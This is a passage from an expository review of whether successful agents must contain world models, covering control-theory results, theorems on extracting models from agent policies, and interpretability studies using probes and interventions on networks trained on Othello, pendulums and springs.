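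The philosopher William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve relies on it. The angle also meets the three conditions for representation that Geiger and colleagues adopt: it carries information about the speed, the linkage uses that information, and the angle can be wrong, for example if the drive belt slips. So the governor probably represents one part of the state, but nothing in it predicts the speed a moment later. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that successful control requires a model of the dynamics, and a weaker one to the claim that it requires a representation of the state.

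In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more generally that a robot doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and the robot can check it through its sensors at any time. He built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, with no central map of the surroundings. The steering projectile also uses its sensors in place of an internal model, but Brooks's argument is much weaker for a launcher that can't correct its throws in flight.

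### The internal model principle

A theorem from control engineering seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the internal model principle. Roughly, if a feedback controller eliminates the error caused by a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the properties of the controlled machine change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

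The simplest instance is integral control, in which a controller adds up past errors. Suppose a launcher fires repeatedly at one target in a steady headwind that shortens every throw by two metres. If it always aims beyond the target by half the latest shortfall, it never gets there. It settles on an extra 0.67 metres and keeps falling 1.33 metres short. Now suppose it keeps a running total c instead, and after each throw adds half the latest shortfall e:

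cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + ½eₖ.

The shortfall then halves with each throw, from 2 metres to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards zero. Once the error has gone, the running total stays at 2 metres. The effect of the steady wind, d, also stays the same from throw to throw (dₖ₊₁ = dₖ). Because both follow this rule, the running total is a copy of the process behind the disturbance. If the wind rose and fell with a fixed period, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

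This is a stronger notion of a model than Conant and Ashby's because the controller's internal state corresponds to the state of something outside it and changes as that thing does. But the controller models the disturbance. The total would also settle at two metres if a weak spring caused the shortfall, and nothing in it corresponds to a ball in flight. The principle also doesn't apply to a launcher that gets only one throw, which has no feedback loop.

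*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle to a different idea of a model, in which an observer interprets a system's internal states as beliefs about something hidden. For example, an observer could interpret the running total as the launcher's belief about the wind. The result requires the controller to fully observe the system it controls, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

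### Beliefs that an observer can always supply

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They consider a regulator and an environment that affect each other in steps, and call some of the pair's combined states good. The regulator is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the pair never leaves once it starts there.

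A thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the temperature reaches 21°C and on again when it falls to 19°C. From minute to minute, the heater and room cycle through four combinations: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C.

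These attributed beliefs also update consistently with new readings. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 21°C. Somebody who understood the room would conclude that the temperature is now 21°C, and the thermostat switches to "off", the state whose attributed belief includes that temperature. The belief attributed to the thermostat is vaguer than that person's, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to discard details. They prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met.

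Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one permanent belief to it, that the door is in one of the positions where it should be. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues also stress that these beliefs depend on the observer's decisions about where the system ends, what its goal is and which collection of states to use.

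Saying that a good regulator behaves "as if" it had a model adds no evidence about its internal workings, because under the theorem a system regulates successfully if and only if an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it. The observer also supplies the model's content, since the theorem takes the actual environment as the subject of the beliefs. An observer could credit the steering projectile with beliefs about a world that obeys Newton's laws, but all the mechanics would be in the observer's description, as it was in the translation that made a dial and a stopwatch mirror the flight of a ball.

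The approach is more useful for comparing systems by how much their attributed beliefs vary with their internal states. A thermostat with two states, for example, can have at most two attributed beliefs.

### Extracting a model from an agent with many goals

Richens and colleagues give a procedure for finding an agent's model that needs access only to the agent's policy. Because the procedure is the same for every agent, an observer has less chance to add their own knowledge of physics to the model.

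Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent observes the state exactly, never acts at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It also receives a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

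Suppose a robot throws a ball at a bucket from a marked spot, and because of gusts of wind only 30% of throws go in. To recover the 30% from the robot's choices, we give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise a green flag and then get at most k of ten throws in, or raise a red flag and then get more than k in. After each throw it fetches the ball and returns to the spot. We need to see only the flag, because it shows which option the robot chose.

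If k is 0, green has a 3% chance of success, so a perfect robot raises the red flag. If k is 2, green has a 38% chance and red 62%, so it raises the red flag again. At k = 3, green has 65% and red 35%, so the robot switches to green. Dividing this switching point by the 10 throws gives 0.3. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a full set of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

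An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may choose the worse option whenever that option's chance is at least 60% of the better one's. It could therefore already raise the green flag at k = 2, since 38% is just over 60% of 62%, and our estimate would drop to 0.2. Longer sequences of throws reduce this kind of error, because the range of k in which the two options have similar chances becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability is at most

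√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 throws, since each throw takes two sub-goals and the flag adds one. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take a depth of about 5,600. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate still has an error of at most 0.032 if it maintains that rate for goals of depth 5,001.

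Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 again, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore do well on all these goals while its policy contains almost no information about an event that happens once in a hundred attempts.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the average error shrank as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

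However, these agents planned with explicit models learned from their training data. The extraction procedure had no access to those models, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't show whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. For the least trained agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155, presumably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

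Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains the model, but don't show that the agent uses it, for example to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a simulator would. The theorem establishes only one of the three conditions for representation, that the policy carries the information.

Even so, this is stronger than a model that an observer reads into the policy, because the extraction procedure contains no physics and would return the wrong probabilities if we applied it to a policy that chose flags badly.

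A more serious worry is that the premise nearly assumes the conclusion. Choosing a flag correctly is almost the same task as answering a question about a probability, so it is not very surprising that the agent's choices reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the goals are simple navigation tasks that a general agent ought to manage, and they note that the proof uses only a small subset of them. This reply is reasonable for an agent that is supposed to follow any instruction, but much less so for a network trained only to hit targets.

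### One throw, or many small steps

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents with only immediate goals. Such an agent acts once and succeeds if the next state is one of its goal states. Even if the agent always chooses the best action, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. To prove this, they consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. All policies are then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so knowing the agent's policy can't narrow them down.

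A throw treated as a single action fits this description. The target sets the goal, the angle is the action and the landing place is the next state. So we can't infer anything definite about where balls land from a launcher's policy alone, even if the launcher is perfect.

But we usually know how well the launcher performs as well as its policy. The second theorem assumes only that the agent does as well as possible, and the best possible performance may still be poor. If the angle made no difference, no launcher could hit targets at different distances, so a record of such hits rules that possibility out. If a launcher fires at 25.9° and hits a target 8 metres away, then balls fired at 25.9° travel 8 metres. From all its angles we can reconstruct the range formula over the distances it covers. However, we can do the same with the stored table, and the reconstruction doesn't include the ball's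 height or speed along the way.

Dividing the flight into many small steps wouldn't make the first theorem apply to this launcher, because the launcher makes only one decision. The theorem might apply to a network that steers a projectile thousands of times per flight, but only if the network also accepts many different goals and achieves them at close to the best possible rate. Such goals could include passing through one point and then another, or doing so at most k times in a series of flights. A network that only steers toward whatever is in the middle of its camera's view has a single goal, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

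Suppose a steering network did meet the conditions. If no wind or other source of chance affects the flight, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) and the bound on the error are both zero. Richens and colleagues explain why even an unreliable agent would reveal the dynamics exactly. If a transition never happens, an option that requires it cannot succeed, so an agent with any failure rate below 1 has to choose the alternative. This precision comes from the premise, because in a deterministic world each either-or goal becomes a yes-or-no question about what happens next, and the theorem applies only to agents that get every relevant question right.

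The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real flight, because it needs a finite number of states, and position and velocity vary continuously. We could make the states finite by dividing the possible values into small cells. But two projectiles that start in different parts of the same cell may end up in different cells, so the transitions between cells would have probabilities between 0 and 1 although the physics involves no chance. The next cell would also depend partly on cells before the current one, which the theorem doesn't allow.

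### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, vary the environment instead of the goal. Their agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. They describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities involved. An intervention then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and the agent has to decide well with a description of the change but no retraining.

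Suppose cold weather affects a launcher only by weakening its spring, so the launcher must aim higher on cold days. If someone fits a device that keeps the spring warm, and the launcher receives this information, the weather should no longer affect its aim. A launcher that adapts correctly to this and every other change must have a policy that encodes how temperature affects the spring.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions under all such changes determine the causal diagram and probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also recovered approximate causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments.

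This theorem doesn't directly cover a launcher that copes with changes in gravity. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environmental variables that determine the utility, but a launch angle influences where the ball lands. We could avoid the problem by removing the landing place from the diagram and letting the utility function calculate the score directly from the angle, distance, launch speed and gravity. However, the theorem also assumes that we already know the utility function, so we would be supplying the laws of flight ourselves. We could recover only how gravity and launch speed vary and what causes them to vary. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because they introduced the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

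Richens and colleagues compare the two results and point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Transition probabilities give the chance of two variables having certain values at the next step, but they generally don't show whether one of those variables influences the other.

### Random policies and hidden states

Many trained agents choose some of their actions at random, and few observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the extraction theorem to both cases. For random policies, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would still achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would carry no information. The error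 bound is also weaker. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the real states and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. As Cifuentes remarks, it can achieve a goal without realising it. The agent only has to choose its first action carefully, because that action commits it to "at most k" or "more than k", and choosing well requires the transition probability. He adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

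He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that observes the state and doesn't act at random. The agent only has to choose between a run of r successes and a run of s failures, and its choice shows whether Pʳ is larger or smaller than (1 − P)ˢ. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. This partly answers the complaint that the goals are artificial, although a network trained to hit targets still couldn't take them as input.

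In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe. They assume that the environment resets after each episode, as when somebody reloads a launcher. Resets make it possible to recreate a history and test the agent's choices repeatedly from the same point. Imperfect resets add only a small, bounded error.

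The results above all require good performance on every relevant goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires it only on average, which is closer to how people test real systems. In his proofs, the agent bets on whether an event will happen. If the event has a 90% chance and the agent's success rate is at least 90% of the best possible rate, it can place the wrong bet at most about 11% of the time. Like Richens and colleagues, he concludes that immediate goals don't require an accurate model.

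When part of the state is hidden, simple bets show which outcome an agent treats as more likely, but not the probability it uses. The best bet is the same whether the agent treats an event's probability as 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. The odds at which the agent switches to the lottery reveal the probability it uses.

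Nayebi also proves a theorem about memory that resembles Wentworth's. An agent that does well must store different things after two histories that call for confident but opposite bets. Suppose a launcher records a falling ball on either the Earth or the Moon and must later bet on whether a 25.9° throw will travel more than 20 metres. The right answer is no on the Earth and yes on the Moon, so its memory has to differ between the two places. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If every bet concerned throws on the Earth, the launcher wouldn't need to store the strength of gravity.

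### How much a single-goal policy reveals

A network that hits targets typically has one goal, so the relevant case is a policy that is optimal for a single goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, show that such a policy provides exactly N log₂ m bits of information about an environment with N states and m actions. This holds for any non-constant reward function of the state.

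The proof assumes that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely at the start. With N states and m actions, there are mᴺ policies that assign one action to each state. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of the two chosen actions in every state where it differs from another policy gives an environment where the other policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is optimal reduces the possibilities by a factor of mᴺ, so it provides N log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

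For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, this comes to about 46 bits. Fully describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, and writing even one of them exactly could take infinitely many bits. An optimal policy for one goal therefore contains some information about the environment, but far less than a complete model. With enough goals, however, the extraction theorem lets us recover all the probabilities as accurately as we like.

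Writing such a policy down as a table of actions also takes exactly N log₂ m bits, so every part of the table carries information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside an agent, and their result applies equally to a lookup table and a simulator.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption of complete ignorance, which treats worlds without laws as typical. Somebody who knew the range formula could work out the launcher's whole table from a single entry, while somebody who knew no mechanics would learn something new from every entry.

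## Reading a small network's internals: probes and interventions

The theorems about successful agents don't show what form the information takes inside a network. To find out, researchers record the network's activations and search them for physical quantities. They mostly study small networks and simple systems, such as a pendulum or a mass on a spring, where they already know every quantity that could matter.

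### Fitting a linear probe

Take the launcher that has to aim on an unknown planet after observing a dropped ball. Suppose its network receives the time the ball takes to fall one metre, and then the distance to a target. A researcher wants to know whether the network works out g along the way. She runs it on 5,000 simulated throws, each with a different g, and records the activations h₁ to h₁₀₀ of the 100 units in one layer. Using 4,000 of the throws, she finds the constant b and the weights w₁ to w₁₀₀ for which the formula

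ĝ = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₀h₁₀₀

comes closest to the true values of g. This formula is the linear probe. She then applies it to the other 1,000 throws and calculates

R² = 1 − Σ(g − ĝ)² / Σ(g − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the average value of g. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always returns the average scores 0.

A probe can score well without measuring how strong gravity is. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) reports an R² of 0.82 for the gravity acting on airborne bodies in a network that generates human movement, but the score mostly reflects whether a body floats or falls. Suppose half the bodies float and the rest fall with accelerations spread evenly between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. A probe that returns 0 for every floating body and 10 for every falling one gets an R² of 0.97 without distinguishing 8 from 12.

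The researcher should also run the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The fall time t is in the input, and for a fall of one metre g is 2/t². A hundred random units compute a hundred different functions of t, and a weighted sum of them may approximate g quite well. If the probe scores as high on the untrained copy as on the trained network, it has not detected anything learned in training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a transformer trained on planetary orbits, where the R² for position was about 0 before training and 0.86 afterwards.

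A second control tests how well the probe itself can memorise labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations. A linear probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, with 97.2% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising the labels word by word. The linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on these labels. A small neural network used as the probe reached 92.8%, but it was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real parts of speech (97.3%). Because the neural network can memorise so many labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent them.

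*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, at which the best possible model only memorises. In physics experiments, throws rarely repeat exactly as words do, so researchers shuffle the true values among the throws instead of giving each distinct input a random label. Even a very flexible probe can't then predict the values for new throws, so a score of zero doesn't show that the probe was simple enough. The untrained network is usually a more informative comparison.

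A low score is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have looked for the quantity in the wrong form. A pendulum's angle jumps from 360° to 0° when the pendulum goes over the top, and a weighted sum of smoothly changing activations can't easily reproduce that jump. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting probes to the angle's cosine and sine. According to *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), a linear probe for how a quantity changes will do worse when the dynamics is strongly nonlinear, even if the network predicts well.

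### The board inside Othello-GPT

Much of the current work on physics follows a study of a board game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they removed from the training data all games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. The network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

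A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong on over 20% of squares, little better than on an untrained network. When the probe was a small neural network, the error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed at about 26% on the untrained one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than by colour. The activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches between these categories at every turn, so no fixed weighted sum of the activations can recover its colour. The new probe labelled 99.6% of squares correctly.

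Still, a probe shows only that the board can be read from the activations. To test whether the network uses the board, both teams changed the activations as if one disc had been turned over, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in succession, because later layers would otherwise use unedited activations. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 wrong or missing moves without an edit, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method, and 0.10 with Nanda and colleagues' method. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network must be deriving its moves from something like a board.

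Most of this evidence concerns the board position, which is a state. But Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that marks which discs the latest move turned over, and these flips are part of the game's dynamics. When they subtracted that direction for one disc, the predicted moves changed mostly as if the disc had not been turned over.

How the network works out the board is less clear. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that it uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure for turning discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) similarly describes individual units by decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the game. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than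 the one where the full board can be read. Their explanation is that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably has more than one way of finding them.

For a launcher, the equivalent would be a network that accurately encodes a ball's position and velocity in its activations but updates them using hundreds of local rules, none of which resembles a law of motion.

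Later researchers have mostly upheld the original finding about the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence for it from seven families of language models. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes the task harder by varying the rules, so that the same list of moves can produce different boards. However, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that networks with few layers contain a readable representation of the board but don't use it to choose moves.

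### A pendulum's energy, readable but unused

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found a clear case of this in physics. They trained a network to take a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predict both a moment later. For a pendulum of length l, the energy is proportional to

½ω² + (g/l)(1 − cos θ),

which stays constant throughout a swing if there is no friction. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. It would be natural to conclude that the network had discovered the conservation of energy and relied on it.

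To test this, Liao and Cao took the direction u in the activations that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, and replaced the value along it with the value from a pendulum in another state, the donor:

h′ = h + u(u·h_donor − u·h).

If the prediction depends on energy, the edit should shift it in line with the energy difference between the two pendulums. The correlation between the shift and the energy difference was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than one along a random direction. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new output on the same activations to predict the angle at which the pendulum turns back, which depends only on energy. The same edit had a strong effect on this new output, with a correlation of 0.97.

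The first result is unsurprising, since the angle and velocity already determine what happens next. The second mainly reflects the new output, which could hardly have worked any other way. But both results came from the same activations and the same probe, so no one could have predicted from the R² of 1.00 which result to expect.

A failed edit isn't conclusive either, because a network may hold several copies of a quantity, and overwriting one leaves the others in place. Liao and Cao found no effect when they replaced as many as 16 dimensions at once, which makes hidden copies less likely. A successful edit can also mislead. For example, total momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so when velocities are among the outputs, editing momentum can change the prediction for purely algebraic reasons. Liao and Cao treat such quantities separately.

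They also trained 12 networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. The probe scored 1.00 on every one. On unfamiliar data, six networks were right every time and the other six were right only 14% of the time. The intervention test separated the two groups. This is a good argument for testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds, although the evidence comes from a single artificial task.

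*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave language models the past values of a physical system and found activations that correlate with the system's energy. The correlation alone does not show whether the models' predictions depend on energy.

Changing one prediction is also a fairly weak test of a network that predicts step after step, since the network might drift back to its original course. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires that a single edit produce the intended trajectory, and compares it with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. *Compact but Moving* (2026) describes a network that passed this kind of test in a simulated world of two objects. After one edit, confined to four dimensions and meant to change a velocity, the network followed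 the new course for 12 steps on its own.

Some researchers look for the part of a network that handles an event, without choosing a quantity in advance. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows a transformer learning to predict colliding grains. The paper computes a measure for the attention heads that pass information between grains. The measure starts out positive, which means that the network is less suited to states with many collisions, and turns negative just as the error on colliding grains drops sharply. The same measure for the whole network shows no such change, which suggests that the skill develops in those heads.

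### How transformers predict a spring

A pendulum's energy is unnecessary for predicting its next state, so its absence from the computation reveals little about how the network does predict. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked instead for quantities that a method of prediction would require. They chose the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, which obeys

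ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0.

Here x is the displacement from the resting position, and each dot stands for a rate of change, so ẋ is the velocity v and ẍ is the acceleration. The frequency ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates, and γ is the damping that brings it to rest. Their main experiment had no damping. They trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 sequences of positions and velocities. The frequency and the interval Δt between readings varied between sequences, so a network had to infer what it needed to know about them from the earlier readings.

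The equation can be written as a 2×2 matrix A that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change. Its top row is (0, 1) and its bottom row is (−ω₀², −2γ). Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard methods for computing the next state from A.

A linear multistep method computes the next state as a weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change, with fixed weights, and requires the matrix AΔt. A Taylor expansion multiplies only the latest state by the first few terms of the series 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …. It requires powers of AΔt, and the researchers searched for the third. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by e^(AΔt), the sum of the whole infinite series. Unlike the other two methods, it is exact for any interval length.

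Without damping, the matrix exponential gives

x′ = x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

v′ = v cos(ω₀Δt) − ω₀x sin(ω₀Δt).

Suppose a mass is at x = 0.6 with v = 0.8, the frequency is 2 radians per second and the interval is 0.524 seconds. Then ω₀Δt is 60°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866. The next position is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.866 = 0.646, and the next velocity is 0.8 × 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.866 = −0.639. A Taylor expansion that stops at the third power gives 0.613 and −0.666, which is fairly close. But if the interval is five times as long, the cosine is again 0.5, while the expansion gives −12.7. The training data included intervals of that length, so a network that relied on a short expansion would have made very large errors on them.

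### Four criteria for saying that a network uses a method

Kantamneni and colleagues worked out their criteria on an easier task, in which a network receives pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with w unknown, and has to predict the next y. Even here, the network can answer correctly without calculating w. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, it can multiply y₁ by x₂/x₁ instead of calculating w = y₁/x₁ and multiplying that by x₂.

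In one study, a network counts as using a method if it meets four criteria. First, a probe can read the method's intermediate quantity from the network's activations. Second, networks where the quantity is easier to read also predict better. Third, the quantity can be used to predict most of the variation in some layer's activations. Fourth, changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts. The study treats the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The fourth was hard to meet. When the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 in 25 networks trained on the easier task, the edit worked fully in four and partly in five.

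For the undamped oscillator, the matrix exponential did best on every criterion. Each cell in the table gives the number for undamped motion first, then the number for lightly damped motion.

| Evidence | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe for the quantity | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation between readability and accuracy | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
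| Share of the activations' variation explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

The researchers replaced a layer's activations with what they would be if they depended only on e^(AΔt). After this substitution, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. The researchers also substituted activations calculated for a different interval. In the example above, changing ω₀Δt from 60° to 90° should change the prediction to x′ = 0.4 and v′ = −1.2, although the input stays the same. Interventions of this kind worked best with the matrix exponential, even in the network whose activations fitted the other two methods best.

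The moderate scores of the other methods may be by-products of the matrix exponential, since e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the quantities from the other two methods scored about as well on the first and third criteria as they had in the real networks.

The results for damped motion are much weaker. All three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method the researchers didn't consider. The researchers had also shortened the intervals for this experiment, which makes approximate methods more accurate. Precision also matters less because a damped mass soon comes to rest.

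For undamped motion, this is good evidence that many of the networks contain a rule for getting from one state to the next and rely on it. If a world model is defined as a predictor, this rule is an implicit model of the dynamics. The evidence is limited, though, because "guessing" here means always predicting the average of the data, which is easy to beat, and seven networks failed to beat it.

The rule also differs somewhat from the law of the spring, because a network could find the matrix that turns each state into the next without working out ω₀, Δt or A. Three successive readings are normally enough to solve for that matrix, much as one pair of numbers is enough to solve for w. Solving for the matrix would also explain a result that surprised Kantamneni and colleagues. Networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they die down could predict heavily damped springs, which return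 to rest without oscillating. The formulas for the two motions look very different, but in both cases a fixed matrix turns each state into the next.

### When the velocity is missing

Those networks received velocities as well as positions. With positions alone, a network has to recover the rest of the state from the past. For an undamped spring, this takes only the last two positions:

xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

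The spring's stiffness, the mass and the interval between readings affect the prediction only through one number, cos(ω₀Δt), just as launch speed and gravity affect a projectile's range only through v²/g. A network can therefore predict one spring's motion perfectly at one interval without representing any of the three separately.

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, showed that a network's design can rule out even this simple formula. They used a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines earlier tokens, and removed almost everything else. A head gives every earlier token a positive weight, and one multiplier then scales the total, so the coefficients for the two past positions must have the same sign. The network reproduced the motion of a stiff, lightly damped spring read 25 times a second, for which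 both coefficients are negative (about −0.4 and −1). It failed on a spring a quarter as stiff, for which they are about 1.2 and −1, but adding a second head solved the problem.

Another experiment used two masses joined by springs, whose state consists of four numbers. When the network received the position of only one mass, it needed four past readings to predict that mass's motion; three weren't enough. A network can therefore use more past readings to compensate for a hidden part of the state, and a probe for the missing velocity should use activations that combine several readings.

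### Whether two networks learn the same theory

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether networks that learn the same motion equally well also learn it in the same form. It uses a network called MASS, which learns one function S of position and velocity for each physical system. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms made from position, velocity and the derivatives of S. S and the final layer's weights together make up the network's "theory". Each "scientist" is a copy of MASS that starts training from different random weights.

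The 172 terms can express both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian formulations of mechanics. For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the Hamiltonian version of S is ½v² + ½x², and the acceleration is −∂S/∂x. The Lagrangian version is ½v² − ½x², and the acceleration is ∂S/∂x divided by ∂²S/∂v². Both formulas give an acceleration of −x.

One network trained only on the spring spread its weight over 42 terms, although a single term would have been enough. In another network, also learning a pendulum, motion under gravity and a relativistic spring reduced the number of terms that mattered for the original spring from 20 to 6. Some networks that had learned the earlier systems failed when a harder one was added.

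Fu and colleagues conclude, with some caveats, that networks trained on the same system learn the same theory. They trained 50 networks on each system, reduced each network's 172 terms to the one combination that varied most, and found that these combinations were strongly correlated between networks. But they also report that for the simple systems this combination mostly matches the true acceleration. All the networks have to predict that acceleration, so the correlation between accurate networks is weak evidence that they share a theory.

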